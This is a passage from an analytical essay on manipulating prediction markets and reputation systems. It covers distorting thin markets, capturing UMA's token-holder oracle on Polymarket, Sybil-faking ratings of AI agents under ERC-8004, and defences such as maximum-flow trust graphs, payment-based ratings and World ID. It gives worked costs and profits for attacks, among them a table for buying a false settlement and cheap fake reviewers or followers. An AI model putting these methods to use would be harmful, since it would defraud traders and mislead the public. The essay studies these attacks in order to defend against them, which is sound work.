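Other traders can profit from an operator's losses. In the example with b = 100, a trader who knows that the true chance is 50% can buy "No" shares until the price falls from 0.70 back to 0.50. This costs $33.65 and earns an average profit of about $8.70, which equals the operator's expected loss. If the operator pushes the price back up 24 times in a day and someone corrects it each time, the operator's expected loss grows to about $209.

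Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make a market's price more accurate on average. In their model, the other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are about this, the more they can earn from good information, so they have more reason to research the question.

Putting money at risk protects a market only if the reward for correcting a price is large enough to pay for the research. In a thin market with b = 5, an operator can move the price from 0.50 to 0.70 for $2.55, and a trader who corrects it earns 44 cents on average. Few people would spend an evening researching a local election for that amount.

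Traders may also correct the price too late. If a journalist quotes the distorted price at noon, it doesn't matter to the operator if traders correct it by one o'clock. A distortion shortly before voters or officials make a decision could work the same way.

The prospect of a loss also does not deter a buyer who values the publicity more. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the October 2004 attack on TradeSports involved about $20,000. The trader would have lost a little over 10% of that by buying the contracts back immediately. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the attack, and a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000. The attack failed to change the price for more than a few minutes, but it may have been a cheap way to get publicity.

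### What AI traders could change

AI could make it profitable to correct prices in much smaller markets. Metaculus's leading bot makers spent about $1.40 per question. At that cost, correcting the distortion in the example would pay for the research whenever b was above 16. But the AI would also have to research undistorted markets. If only one market in ten is distorted, it would spend $14 for each distortion it finds, and b would have to be above 160. Researching only markets where the price has suddenly moved could save money, but would miss gradual changes.

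Evidence from Manifold gives some reason to doubt that bots will quickly correct distorted prices. During Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment, bots already did a large share of the trading there and looked for prices that seemed wrong, yet the distortions lasted for months. However, most of the experiment took place in early 2024, and the best AI forecasters are far better now.

AI traders could also make a distortion last longer if they treat the market price as evidence. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, closely followed the market prices it was shown. An agent like that would mostly accept a false price instead of betting against it, much like the traders in Smart and colleagues' model who copy the price.

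Even honest AI traders could cause a pricing error if many of them used the same model. A market weights traders by money, so it doesn't need to exclude AI accounts to keep them from outvoting people. But the whale formula also applies to a group of traders who share a mistake. If agents with 40% of the money all overestimated a candidate's chances by 10 points, they would raise the price by about 4 points, even if no operator planned it.

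### Thin political markets in 2026

Early in 2026, a Polymarket user called Fine-Tributary spent more than $44,000 on contracts for Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, to become governor of California. The market's estimate of his chances rose to 96%, while his support in polls was about 4%. The Thai business daily Bangkokbiznews (2026) describes how cheaply a trader can create an apparent front-runner, and reports that other traders gradually brought the price down. By then, the New York Post and California Post had reported a surge of support for Mahan, and social media influencers had repeated the claim.

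The 96% figure was clearly far too high, even allowing for the difference between a poll share and a probability of winning. The article gives no reason for the user's bet, which could have been an attempt at publicity or a bad trade. Either way, one person's bet led to headlines about what seemed to be a crowd's opinion.

Some markets would take much less money to move. Bangkokbiznews also describes a CNN segment that cited a market on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, about who would be the next Speaker of the House. That market's total trading volume was only $16,000, and offers in markets of a similar size suggested that a few hundred dollars could move the odds by 10 points.

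By contrast, Kalshi says a trader put more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and moved the odds for only nine seconds, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*. This comes from the company's own study, but it doesn't contradict the other cases, because a busy market can absorb a million dollars even if a few hundred would move a quiet one on the same site.

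News organisations could make thin markets less useful to operators by reporting how much money it would take to move the price by 10 points. They could also quote the average price over time. If TradeSports had published an hourly average, three minutes at 10 points and 57 minutes at 54 would have given 51.8. But real news would also take an hour to show fully in the average. Neither measure would help much if an operator could keep the price wrong for days, as happened on Manifold.

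The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds*, a commentary on foreign influence, proposes that traders disclose large positions in markets on elections and national security. Disclosure would help readers tell one large buyer from a crowd, but an operator could stay below the limit by splitting the position among many accounts. Polymarket checks identities on its American app but lets people trade anonymously on its larger overseas platform, where the rule would therefore be hard to enforce.

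#### The fake polls of August 2026

An operator can also try to mislead honest traders instead of outbidding them. Someone who buys contracts, publishes false news and sells after the price rises could profit, so having money at risk would do little to deter them. Many people suspected such a scheme in August 2026, when an invented company called Median Strategies published polls on the Los Angeles mayoral race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the figures as real, and Mayor Karen Bass shared the Los Angeles poll, which showed her doing well.

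Nobody has shown that the polls were an attempt to manipulate a market. Their 21-year-old creator called them "a short-term social experiment" and said he had placed no related bets. Michigan Public reports that Kalshi found his account but no bets on those races. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, which is weaker evidence because the overseas platform allows anonymous trading. Kalshi also said its markets "barely reacted" to the polls, which, if true, suggests its traders were more sceptical than some of the journalists.

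Suspecting manipulation can do harm even when nobody has manipulated the price. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants acting as managers could use market prices to make decisions. When the managers suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and made worse decisions, even in markets without manipulators.

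## UMA's token votes on Polymarket: when the settlement of bets can be captured

A trader who overpays to bet on a false outcome loses money unless they can also decide the payout. The procedure that decides which outcome occurred is called an oracle. Polymarket's main oracle comes from UMA, a blockchain project whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes.

### From a proposal to a vote

Most markets settle without a vote. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, the proposal becomes final if nobody challenges it for two hours. Anyone can dispute it by putting up an equal bond. Disputers get half of the proposer's bond if they are right and lose their own if they are wrong.

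The first dispute only resets the question so that someone can make a new proposal. A second dispute can send the question to UMA's token holders (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). Disputes are rare, with 1,604 among the 159,447 proposals in Nechepurenko's blockchain records, or about 1%.

Voters can answer "Yes", "No", "Unknown" (which pays both sides half) or "Too early" (which leaves the market open). They must first stake their tokens, and each staked token counts as one vote. They have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 to reveal it. For a result, UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least 5 million tokens to be cast and 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. Otherwise the vote moves to another round. Voters who back a losing answer, or don't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake to those who backed the winning answer.

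### Voting for what others will vote for

UMA's software can't look up the truth, so it rewards voters for agreeing with the majority. This usually works because the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. If a football match ended 2–1, each voter expects the others to report 2–1 and does the same. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point.

The same incentive can favour a false answer. Suppose a voter with 10,000 staked tokens believes the right answer is "No" but thinks "Yes" has a 60% chance of winning. Being on the losing side costs 10 tokens, so voting "No" costs 6 tokens on average and voting "Yes" costs 4. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may stop voting for the answer they believe is true if they see large holders backing another.

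Sealed voting makes it harder to follow a large holder, but voters can still talk. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes traders "thrashing it out in an online chatroom". A large holder who argues for "Yes" there, or who has usually been on the winning side, gives others a reason to expect "Yes" to win. The voter in the example saves only two tokens by following the large holder, so the penalty is too small to force anyone to follow and does little to stop a voter who has bet on the false outcome.

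Voters have even less to go on when the question is ambiguous. In June 2026, an interim agreement with Iran led to a dispute over a $345 million Polymarket market on a peace deal, because the contract required a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Reasonable people could disagree about whether the agreement qualified, so voters had to guess which reading would prevail. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects to token-holder juries in general, arguing that predicting a crowd's answer is different from judging a case.

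### The minerals market of March 2025

The best-known dispute concerned a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. About $7 million had been traded. Between 24 and 25 March, the price of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100%, and the market paid out on "Yes" although the two countries had announced no agreement. They signed a deal only after the deadline. Ukraine's parliament ratified it on 8 May (Romandash, 2025, *Minerals for Weapons*).

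Many traders blamed one large holder. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identified a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which had about 1.3 million UMA tokens and voted "Yes". Posts on X claimed that one holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, or 25% of the vote.

Neither 5 million nor 1.3 million tokens would be enough to decide a vote alone. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the vote, then 20 million were cast, and 1.3 million would be only 6.5%. Under the 65% rule, "Yes" needed at least 13 million. Even a holder with 5 million would have supplied less than two-fifths of that, so most of the winning votes must have come from other people. The holder may have persuaded or intimidated some of them, but there is no way to tell from the totals.

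The financial evidence doesn't clearly point to an attack either. CoinDesk reported that the market's biggest winner made just over $55,000, while BornTooLate.eth's tokens would have cost more than $2 million. A fall of less than 3% in their value would have cost the holder more than the biggest winner made. The wallet had also begun buying the tokens over a year earlier. Someone could have spread bets over many accounts, but nobody appears to have shown that the large "Yes" voters had bet on the market.

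The competing explanation is that voters settled the market too early. UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack, according to CoinDesk (2025). *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* relays an X user's timeline in which voters had already submitted their sealed votes when Polymarket clarified that the market wasn't ready to settle. They could no longer switch to "Too early". They could have refused to reveal their votes, but UMA would have penalised them for not voting. For a holder with 1.3 million tokens, the penalty would have been 1,300 tokens, or roughly $2,000 at the price implied by CoinDesk's estimate.

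This would explain why the clarification had no effect, but it comes from a single user and doesn't explain why people chose "Yes" in the first place. The wording of the market may have contributed, because the bet was on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal. Rubryka's *The deal that never was* describes an earlier stage at which the text was said to be complete and ready to sign, and a voter could have argued that this counted as agreement.

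Polymarket said the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It acknowledged that the settlement was premature, as CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reports, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure". The premature payout is therefore well established, but deliberate capture by one holder is not. Capture and honest disagreement could both have played a part, since a large holder could have taken advantage of the disagreement.

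### What it costs to buy a false outcome

An oracle is secure against a profit-seeking attacker if a false outcome earns less than it costs to produce. UMA originally measured that cost by the price of 51% of its tokens, according to Nethermind's *UMA Protocol*. That overstates the attacker's cost, because the attacker still owns the tokens after the vote and can sell them. The attack pays when

profit on the bets > T × (p₀ − p₁) + penalties

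where T is the number of tokens the attacker needs, p₀ is the average price paid for them and p₁ is the average price at which the attacker can sell them afterwards.

Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each. An attacker buys 13 million of them, or 65%, for $13 million. The attacker also buys 3 million shares in an outcome that has clearly not happened, at 5 cents each. These cost $150,000 and pay $3 million if the vote goes the attacker's way, a profit of $2.85 million. UMA's penalties fall on the losing side, so a successful attacker pays none and even collects about 7,000 tokens from the honest voters. Leaving out that small bonus, the result depends on how far the token's price falls:

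| Fall in the token's price | Loss on 13 million tokens | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.3 million | $1.55 million gain |
| 20% | $2.6 million | $0.25 million gain |
| 50% | $6.5 million | $3.65 million loss |
| 100% | $13 million | $10.15 million loss |

UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, relies on the last row. He told DL News that if the system is broken or manipulated, "the UMA token becomes worthless", so holders want to vote correctly. Buying 13 million tokens would also push the price up, and selling them would push it down, which makes the attack more expensive. But UMA was still settling Polymarket's disputes in late 2026, after the minerals vote had drawn accusations of manipulation around the world, so one disputed result evidently doesn't destroy the token. *SoK* adds that if successful attacks lower the price, the next attack becomes cheaper.

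Lambur's argument is also weaker for individual holders than for holders as a group. A voter with 13,000 tokens would lose $2,600 if the price fell by 20%. If the same voter stood to win $50,000 on a bet, they would profit from supporting the false outcome, even though it would cost holders as a group far more than $50,000.

In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the security condition to 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026. They used each market's open interest, the value of its outstanding bets, as an estimate of an attacker's possible gain, and compared it with the value of 65% of the staked tokens. The possible gain was larger in 24 markets. Open interest probably overstates the gain, because an attacker is unlikely to own every bet on the false side. But the comparison also assumes that the attacker loses their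 whole stake, although UMA takes nothing from a winning majority, so the true number of markets worth attacking could be higher or lower than 24.

Attackers can also use the same tokens in several votes at once. If five disputed markets are voted on in the same round and each offers a profit of $1 million, an attacker who controls the vote can collect $5 million but take the loss from the token's falling price only once. A platform that checks each market separately would miss this combined profit.

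### Why fake accounts gain nothing and large holders gain a lot

Thirteen million tokens carry the same voting weight in one account as in 13,000 accounts with 1,000 each. The penalties are also the same, because UMA charges a percentage of the stake. If one person did use three accounts in the minerals vote, splitting the tokens gained them no extra votes.

Weighting votes by stake protects UMA against Sybil attacks, but it lets the largest token holders control the result. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 held more than 65%. A result needs 65% of the votes, so those 13 could settle any dispute if they agreed, and the top five could block any result. After four failed rounds, a question can be deleted.

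Extra accounts can still hide how concentrated ownership is. Thirteen wallets might belong to 13 people or to three, and a holder who fears criticism can divide a large stake among wallets that look unrelated. Giving each verified person one vote would reduce the power of large holders, but it would again give people a reason to create fake accounts.

### What UMA and Polymarket have changed

The main reform limits who can propose outcomes. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new oracle contract that Polymarket would manage, and UMA's voters approved it in August 2025. Polymarket can now restrict proposals on a market to a list of approved accounts. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%, so a single mistake disqualifies anyone with fewer than 21 proposals.

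In the list's first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Premature proposals had been the most common problem. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 past votes ended in "Too early". The list might have prevented the minerals dispute by blocking the hasty first proposal.

Restricting proposals to approved accounts does nothing about a captured vote, because anyone can still dispute a proposal and the same token holders still decide. Polymarket Guide records a critic's complaint that the problem is how UMA verifies proposals, and that most approved accounts are bots. Using bots matters little if they are accurate. However, a dishonest operator could qualify by proposing a few obvious sports results, then make a false proposal in a market few people are watching. Somebody would have to notice it and dispute it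 within the challenge period.

Polymarket also publishes clarifications of a market's rules, usually before or during a dispute, and now does this more often than it refunds traders afterwards. A timely clarification gives voters an obvious answer to agree on, but it also gives Polymarket more say over the result, which weakens the claim that independent token holders decide. Nechepurenko found that Polymarket's contracts let the company pause a market or settle it manually, though the code doesn't show how often it does so.

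These changes have not ended the complaints. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation. The token vote also remains in use. *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a market that reached its final review in December after traders challenged two "Yes" proposals.

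#### Other ways to settle a market

Automatic data feeds can settle simple questions, such as the price of a cryptocurrency at noon, without a vote. They can't settle questions that require interpreting a peace agreement, and a trader may be able to manipulate the price just before the deadline. Kalshi has its own staff settle markets, which takes the decision away from token holders but requires traders to trust the company.

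Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote and adding a second review. Voters' stakes would stay locked after a market paid out, and anyone could appeal by posting a bond. If a trusted reviewer found the result false, the voters who had supported it would lose their stakes, and the money would compensate the traders they had harmed. An attacker would then face a certain penalty instead of a possible fall in the token's price. Voters would also need to be paid for checking the evidence. In simulations, $480 per market was enough for 99% of the markets that had sufficient stake behind them, even when checking cost each voter an average of $4. The guarantee depends on someone appealing every false result and on the reviewer being right. It also doesn't cover ambiguous questions, where there may be no correct answer to enforce.

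*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests having language models interpret the rules first and leaving unclear cases to people. The models would have no tokens or bets at stake. An operator might instead try to plant false evidence on the websites the models read, so their answers would still need a challenge period.

### When bots change the answer itself

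Someone can profit from manipulation even when UMA's voters are honest, if the market depends on an online count. Suppose a market asks whether an account will reach a million followers by Friday, and it is 2,000 short. The University of Cambridge puts the price of an American phone verification at 26 cents, so 2,000 fake followers would cost $520. An operator who had bought 10,000 "Yes" shares at 20 cents would make $8,000 on the bet. If the market's rules named the displayed count as the source, UMA's voters would be right to answer "Yes".

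The disputed claim that someone rigged Chatbot Arena votes to win bets describes an attack of this kind. A market can reduce the risk by settling on an average over several days, or on a count taken after the site removes fake accounts. Traders can also avoid markets where a small change in the count decides a large payout. Polymarket's markets on how often Elon Musk posts on X have a related weakness that no bot filter can fix, because Musk can change the result by posting once more.

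## Ratings of AI agents on public blockchains: influence that must pass through trusted accounts

ERC-8004 is a technical standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and other blockchains. It is meant to help software choose among services run by strangers. An agent that needs a translation, for example, could look up the available translators and check their ratings before paying one. UMA counts tokens, so a holder gains no votes by splitting a stake among fake accounts, but ERC-8004 counts ratings, and an account pays only the network's transaction fee to submit one.

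### One rule against rating oneself

The standard's identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to its description, and its reputation registry stores ratings. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, originally proposed that an agent authorise each customer before that customer could rate it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this step but acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible, since an operator can authorise their own fake customers. The version that went live in January 2026 has no such step. Its only rule is that an agent's owner, or anyone the owner has authorised to operate it, can't rate it. The software checks only the account that submits the rating, so an owner can get around the rule by opening a second account and sending it enough money for the fee.

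Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating of AI agents on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base networks up to 13 May 2026, about 155,000 in total. On each network, at least 98.7% of ratings came without any evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents normally accept.

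The registry takes a plain average of each agent's ratings and accepts almost any number as a rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that one false 100 would still raise the median agent's average to 90. The fee for that rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base.

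The registry lets readers average the ratings of only the reviewers they choose. The standard's designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that those services had not yet emerged.

### Finding reviewers with a common funder

A new blockchain account needs money for fees before it can do anything, and the record of who sent that money is public. Xiong and colleagues looked up the first account to fund each reviewer, then the account that had funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including across networks, and flagged them as coordinated.

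| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents left with no ratings | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

The last row shows how many agents lost all their ratings when the team removed those from flagged reviewers. Among agents that also had other ratings, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if the flagged reviewers had been promoting them. It rose by 9.1 points on BSC and hardly changed on Base, so simple promotion can't explain most of the activity there.

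Some groups were clearly automated. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73.2% of those ratings were 70. On Base, 80 accounts each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts never made another transaction. The funding rule alone would probably have missed the Base group, because the money came through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), which the rule doesn't count as a funder. The team connected the accounts by finding out who had operated the contract.

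### What shared funding fails to prove

Two strangers can have the same first funder if both withdrew money from the same cryptocurrency exchange. If 100 honest reviewers had each withdrawn from one of five exchange accounts, the rule would put them into five groups and flag them all. Xiong and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate or say that they excluded exchange accounts. The percentages in the table are therefore shares of reviewers with linked funding, which may differ considerably from the shares who were fake.

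*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another innocent reason why accounts may share a funding source. Some companies hold money for many customers and fund all of those customers' agents from one central account. On the blockchain, this looks the same as one operator funding a thousand fake accounts. Ling and colleagues therefore treat common funding as a reason to link accounts, but never as proof that one party controls them. When they grouped accounts, they excluded exchanges from the links.

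The rule in the ratings study may have flagged real customers. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and the rule flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that claimed proofs are worthless because nobody checks them. But they also traced 669 of the payment references to actual transactions, all but one of which went to the same marketplace's escrow account. Operators may have been paying their own agents, or the rule may have flagged genuine buyers whose accounts had the same funder.

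The rule can also miss fake accounts, since an operator can fund each one through a different exchange. The true share of fake reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the share flagged. The lack of evidence of purchases is a stronger reason to distrust the ratings, because it doesn't depend on who owns the accounts.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry limit the combined influence of reviewers with a common funder. This would make the 80 accounts on Base much less useful to their operator. But 1,000 honest people who funded their accounts through the same exchange would also have to share one limit.

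### Measuring trust from a chosen account

A trust graph doesn't require anyone to decide which accounts are fake. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a rule can't be proof against Sybil attacks if it treats all accounts alike and considers only the pattern of links between them.

The proof relies on copying. Suppose 500 accounts have rated one another. An operator opens 500 more and reproduces the original ratings among them, so that each original account has a fake twin. A rule that uses only the pattern of ratings can't distinguish the two halves, so it must give the fake twin of the best-rated account the same score as the original. Xia and Wang (2026) point out in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* that the result covers scores like PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages.

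Copying fails if the rule measures trust from a chosen starting account, because the copied network has no link to that account. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this kind are Sybil-proof, meaning an operator can't raise an account's score by adding fake accounts. One of these rules uses maximum flow, which treats links as pipes of limited capacity and calculates how much can flow from the starting account to another.

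Suppose an operator has 1,000 fake accounts, joined to the honest network by three links with a capacity of one unit each. Any flow from an honest starting account to the fake accounts must pass through those three links, so the fake accounts together receive at most three units. Adding links among the fake accounts doesn't raise this limit. If each vote uses one unit, the 1,000 accounts can together cast at most three votes.

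The system has to calculate the flow to all the voters together. If it scored them one at a time, each of the 1,000 fake accounts could receive up to three units through the same links, giving the operator as many as 3,000 units in total.

With a joint calculation, the difficulty of an attack depends on the number of links to honest accounts, not the number of accounts. An operator who wants 50 votes needs 50 links of capacity one, so the strength of the defence depends on how hard those links are to get.

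Someone also has to choose the starting account. If each user starts from their own, users will see different scores for the same agent, so there is no single score to publish. If the platform chooses, it decides whose trust counts. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) takes the second approach for knowledge bases maintained by AI agents, spreading trust from accounts that administrators have endorsed.

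### How trust graphs fared on social networks

Computer scientists first tried to build such defences from friendships. In SybilGuard (2006), each account traces random routes through its friends, their friends and so on. An honest account accepts a stranger if their routes cross. Routes that begin among fake accounts tend to stay there, because few links lead to honest accounts. Each of those links could still let in some fake accounts, and the number per link grew with the size of the network. SybilLimit (2008) cut that number about 200-fold in tests on a network of a million accounts.

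SumUp (2009) applied maximum flow to votes on online content. In a simple version of the method, a starting account with ten links of capacity one can collect only ten votes, even when thousands of honest people have voted. SumUp therefore gives more capacity to links near the starting account and leaves distant links at one. With high probability, this limits the operator to about one false vote for each link to an honest account. When applied to past votes on the news site Digg, SumUp revealed strong evidence of manipulation in many articles that the site had marked as popular.

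All three systems assume that fake accounts have few links to honest ones. SybilGuard and SybilLimit also need the honest network to be well connected, so that a random route soon reaches any part of it. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim found in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010) that this took much longer in real social networks than the designs had assumed. Viswanath, Post and colleagues showed in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010) that such methods in effect detect the community around the starting account. They may therefore classify honest people in a separate community, such as speakers of another language, as fakes.

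The assumption that fake accounts have few links to real users did no better. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) found that most of the fake accounts it examined on Renren, a Chinese social network, had befriended ordinary users instead of forming a tight group of their own. In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks, and up to 80% of the people they approached accepted their friend requests. Those accounts were crude by today's standards. An AI agent that can keep up a friendly conversation for months would probably form links even more easily.

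ERC-8004 ratings are not much use as links either. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely rated one another, so the network was sparse. Under a draft Ethereum standard, agents would endorse one another and check for a path of endorsements before trusting an unfamiliar agent. If endorsements are free, an operator may be able to collect them as easily as friend requests.

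### Using payments as links

Payments might make better links, since an operator must give up money to pay an honest seller. Many AI agents pay for data and other services through x402, a system that lets software pay for each request in digital dollars.

Counting payments would not be enough, because an operator could create an impressive sales record almost for free. Ling and colleagues studied 136.7 million x402 payments on Base and found that 21.2% went from an account to itself or circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within groups linked by funding or by unusually similar addresses. The companies that process the payments covered the transaction fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

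*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rating that ignores this circular trade. The data cover 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The researchers argue for using payments because too few people leave ratings. They put the total at under 4,000, but the study they cite counted about 155,000. A better reason to use payments is that those ratings lack evidence to support them.

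Anduin rates a seller separately for each buyer. It starts with the sellers the buyer has paid, then finds their other customers and the other sellers those customers have paid. The amount paid sets each link's capacity. In the paper's example, a buyer has paid one seller $4. Another customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, and a second customer has paid $1 to each. The plain maximum flow from the buyer to the new seller is $4, because all of it must pass through the buyer's $4 link.

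Many sellers tie under this rule because their scores all reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending. Ramji and colleagues prefer a version that multiplies the capacity of the buyer's link by the number of other customers who connect the two sellers. Here there are two such customers, so the capacity and the new seller's score both rise to $8.

They prove that an operator who spends m dollars at the buyer's familiar sellers can't raise a fake seller's score above m, however many accounts they use. Payments between the operator's own accounts don't raise this limit. Extra accounts can still help the operator reach it, because they increase the multiplier. If the buyer has spent $4 at a familiar seller, one fake customer who spends $12 there can add only $4 to the score, while three who spend $4 each can add $12.

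#### What manipulation would cost

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a seller they had never used. They also simulated an operator trying to get a fake seller to the top of every buyer's list. The table compares their preferred rating with collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers also bought" lists. Here, collaborative filtering counts the customers that two sellers share.

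| | Anduin | Collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers whose next new seller was ranked first | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | $8,259 | $358 |
| Cost of a place in the top 25 for all 813 | $554 | $50 |
| Cost of first place for the largest buyer | $291 | $1.86 |

The two methods are about equally accurate, but first place costs 23 times as much under Anduin. That price, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. The protection is much weaker if a buyer's software considers a shortlist, because a place in the top 25 costs only 1.3% of that spending. First place for the largest buyer costs 2.3% of what that buyer had spent.

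These costs count money paid to honest sellers as lost, but the operator receives a service in return. Someone who already buys a lot of data from popular sellers has the necessary links and may need to spend very little more. The proof also assumes the operator controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. An operator could run a cheap, honest service until many buyers had paid for it, then use it to refund payments from fake customers. The attack would then cost little more than transaction fees.

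It is also unclear how well the test represents ordinary buyers. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following month. Ramji and colleagues removed accounts' payments to themselves but apparently not payments within linked groups, so some of the 813 may have been scripts. Anduin also needs sellers to have customers in common, but Ling and colleagues found that the typical pair among the 40 busiest recipients on Base had none.

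A payment is weak evidence of quality, since disappointed customers have paid too. In Anduin's data, 51.1% of buyers who paid a seller did so only once. Counting the different days on which a buyer paid gave better predictions, ranking the right seller first for 25.5% of buyers. It would also force an operator to keep paying over many days. But even a loyal customer's payments show only that a seller is good at what that customer buys. Xia and Wang showed the danger in a simulation where an agent's record at one skill also counted towards related skills. An attacker with a perfect record at an easy skill and no record at the target skill won the work by fabricating only one task.

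#### The cost to newcomers

A buyer who has never paid anyone has no starting links, so Anduin can't rate any seller for them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list. They work for Circle, the payments company that issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. One of the lists they cite is Circle's own. Circle therefore has an interest both in ratings that depend on payment records and in the lists that new buyers would use.

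A new seller has no rating until someone connected to the buyer pays it. Forecasters can earn influence through accuracy once outcomes are known, but a new seller first has to find a customer who will buy without a rating. It could create the missing links by opening customer accounts and spending money at established sellers, but an attacker would do the same. Anduin cannot tell the two apart, and the links would cost both the same amount.

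## World ID and personhood credentials: one account per human being

Unlike a trust graph, a personhood credential lets a newcomer with no connections show on their first day that they are human and hold no other account on the service. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) based its proposal on the fact that AI could not pass as a person offline or forge strong cryptography. An issuer checks each applicant in person, or checks a document such as a passport that the applicant had to appear in person to get. Cryptography protects the credential after that, as long as the issuer replaces algorithms when researchers find weaknesses in them.

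The proposal has two requirements:

- **Credential limits.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential. Holders must renew it or regularly prove that it is still theirs, which makes a stolen or sold credential less useful.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** A holder has a different pseudonym on each service. The issuer and the services can't connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

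The limit applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single organisation can shut people out. A person could therefore open one account for each issuer a service accepts. Someone with credentials from three issuers could have cast all three false votes in the simplified Community Notes example. A service could accept only one issuer, but it would then depend entirely on that issuer's honesty.

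### How World ID detects a second account

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to enforce the limit of one account per person. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the technology. The 2024 proposal had three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI, but it endorses no particular system and does not require biometrics.

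A new user looks into an Orb, a device that scans their irises and turns the pattern into an iris code. Software compares this code with those of everyone who enrolled earlier. Tools for Humanity ran the comparison on a server in the original design, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. World later deleted its old codes and began splitting the data into encrypted shares held by several parties, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes*. For example, software could hide the number 7 by giving one party 52 and another −45, which add up to 7. Neither share reveals the 7, but the parties can calculate with their shares and publish only the result, which for World is whether the new user matches anyone already enrolled. Biometric Update reports that outside institutions, including a centre at UC Berkeley, run the computers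 for this, and that Tools for Humanity and the World Foundation do not.

The comparison has to be extremely accurate because the software checks every newcomer against every earlier user. If it wrongly matched two strangers once in a billion comparisons, it would turn away about 1.8% of honest newcomers with 18 million people enrolled. At one error in a trillion, it would turn away about one in 55,000.

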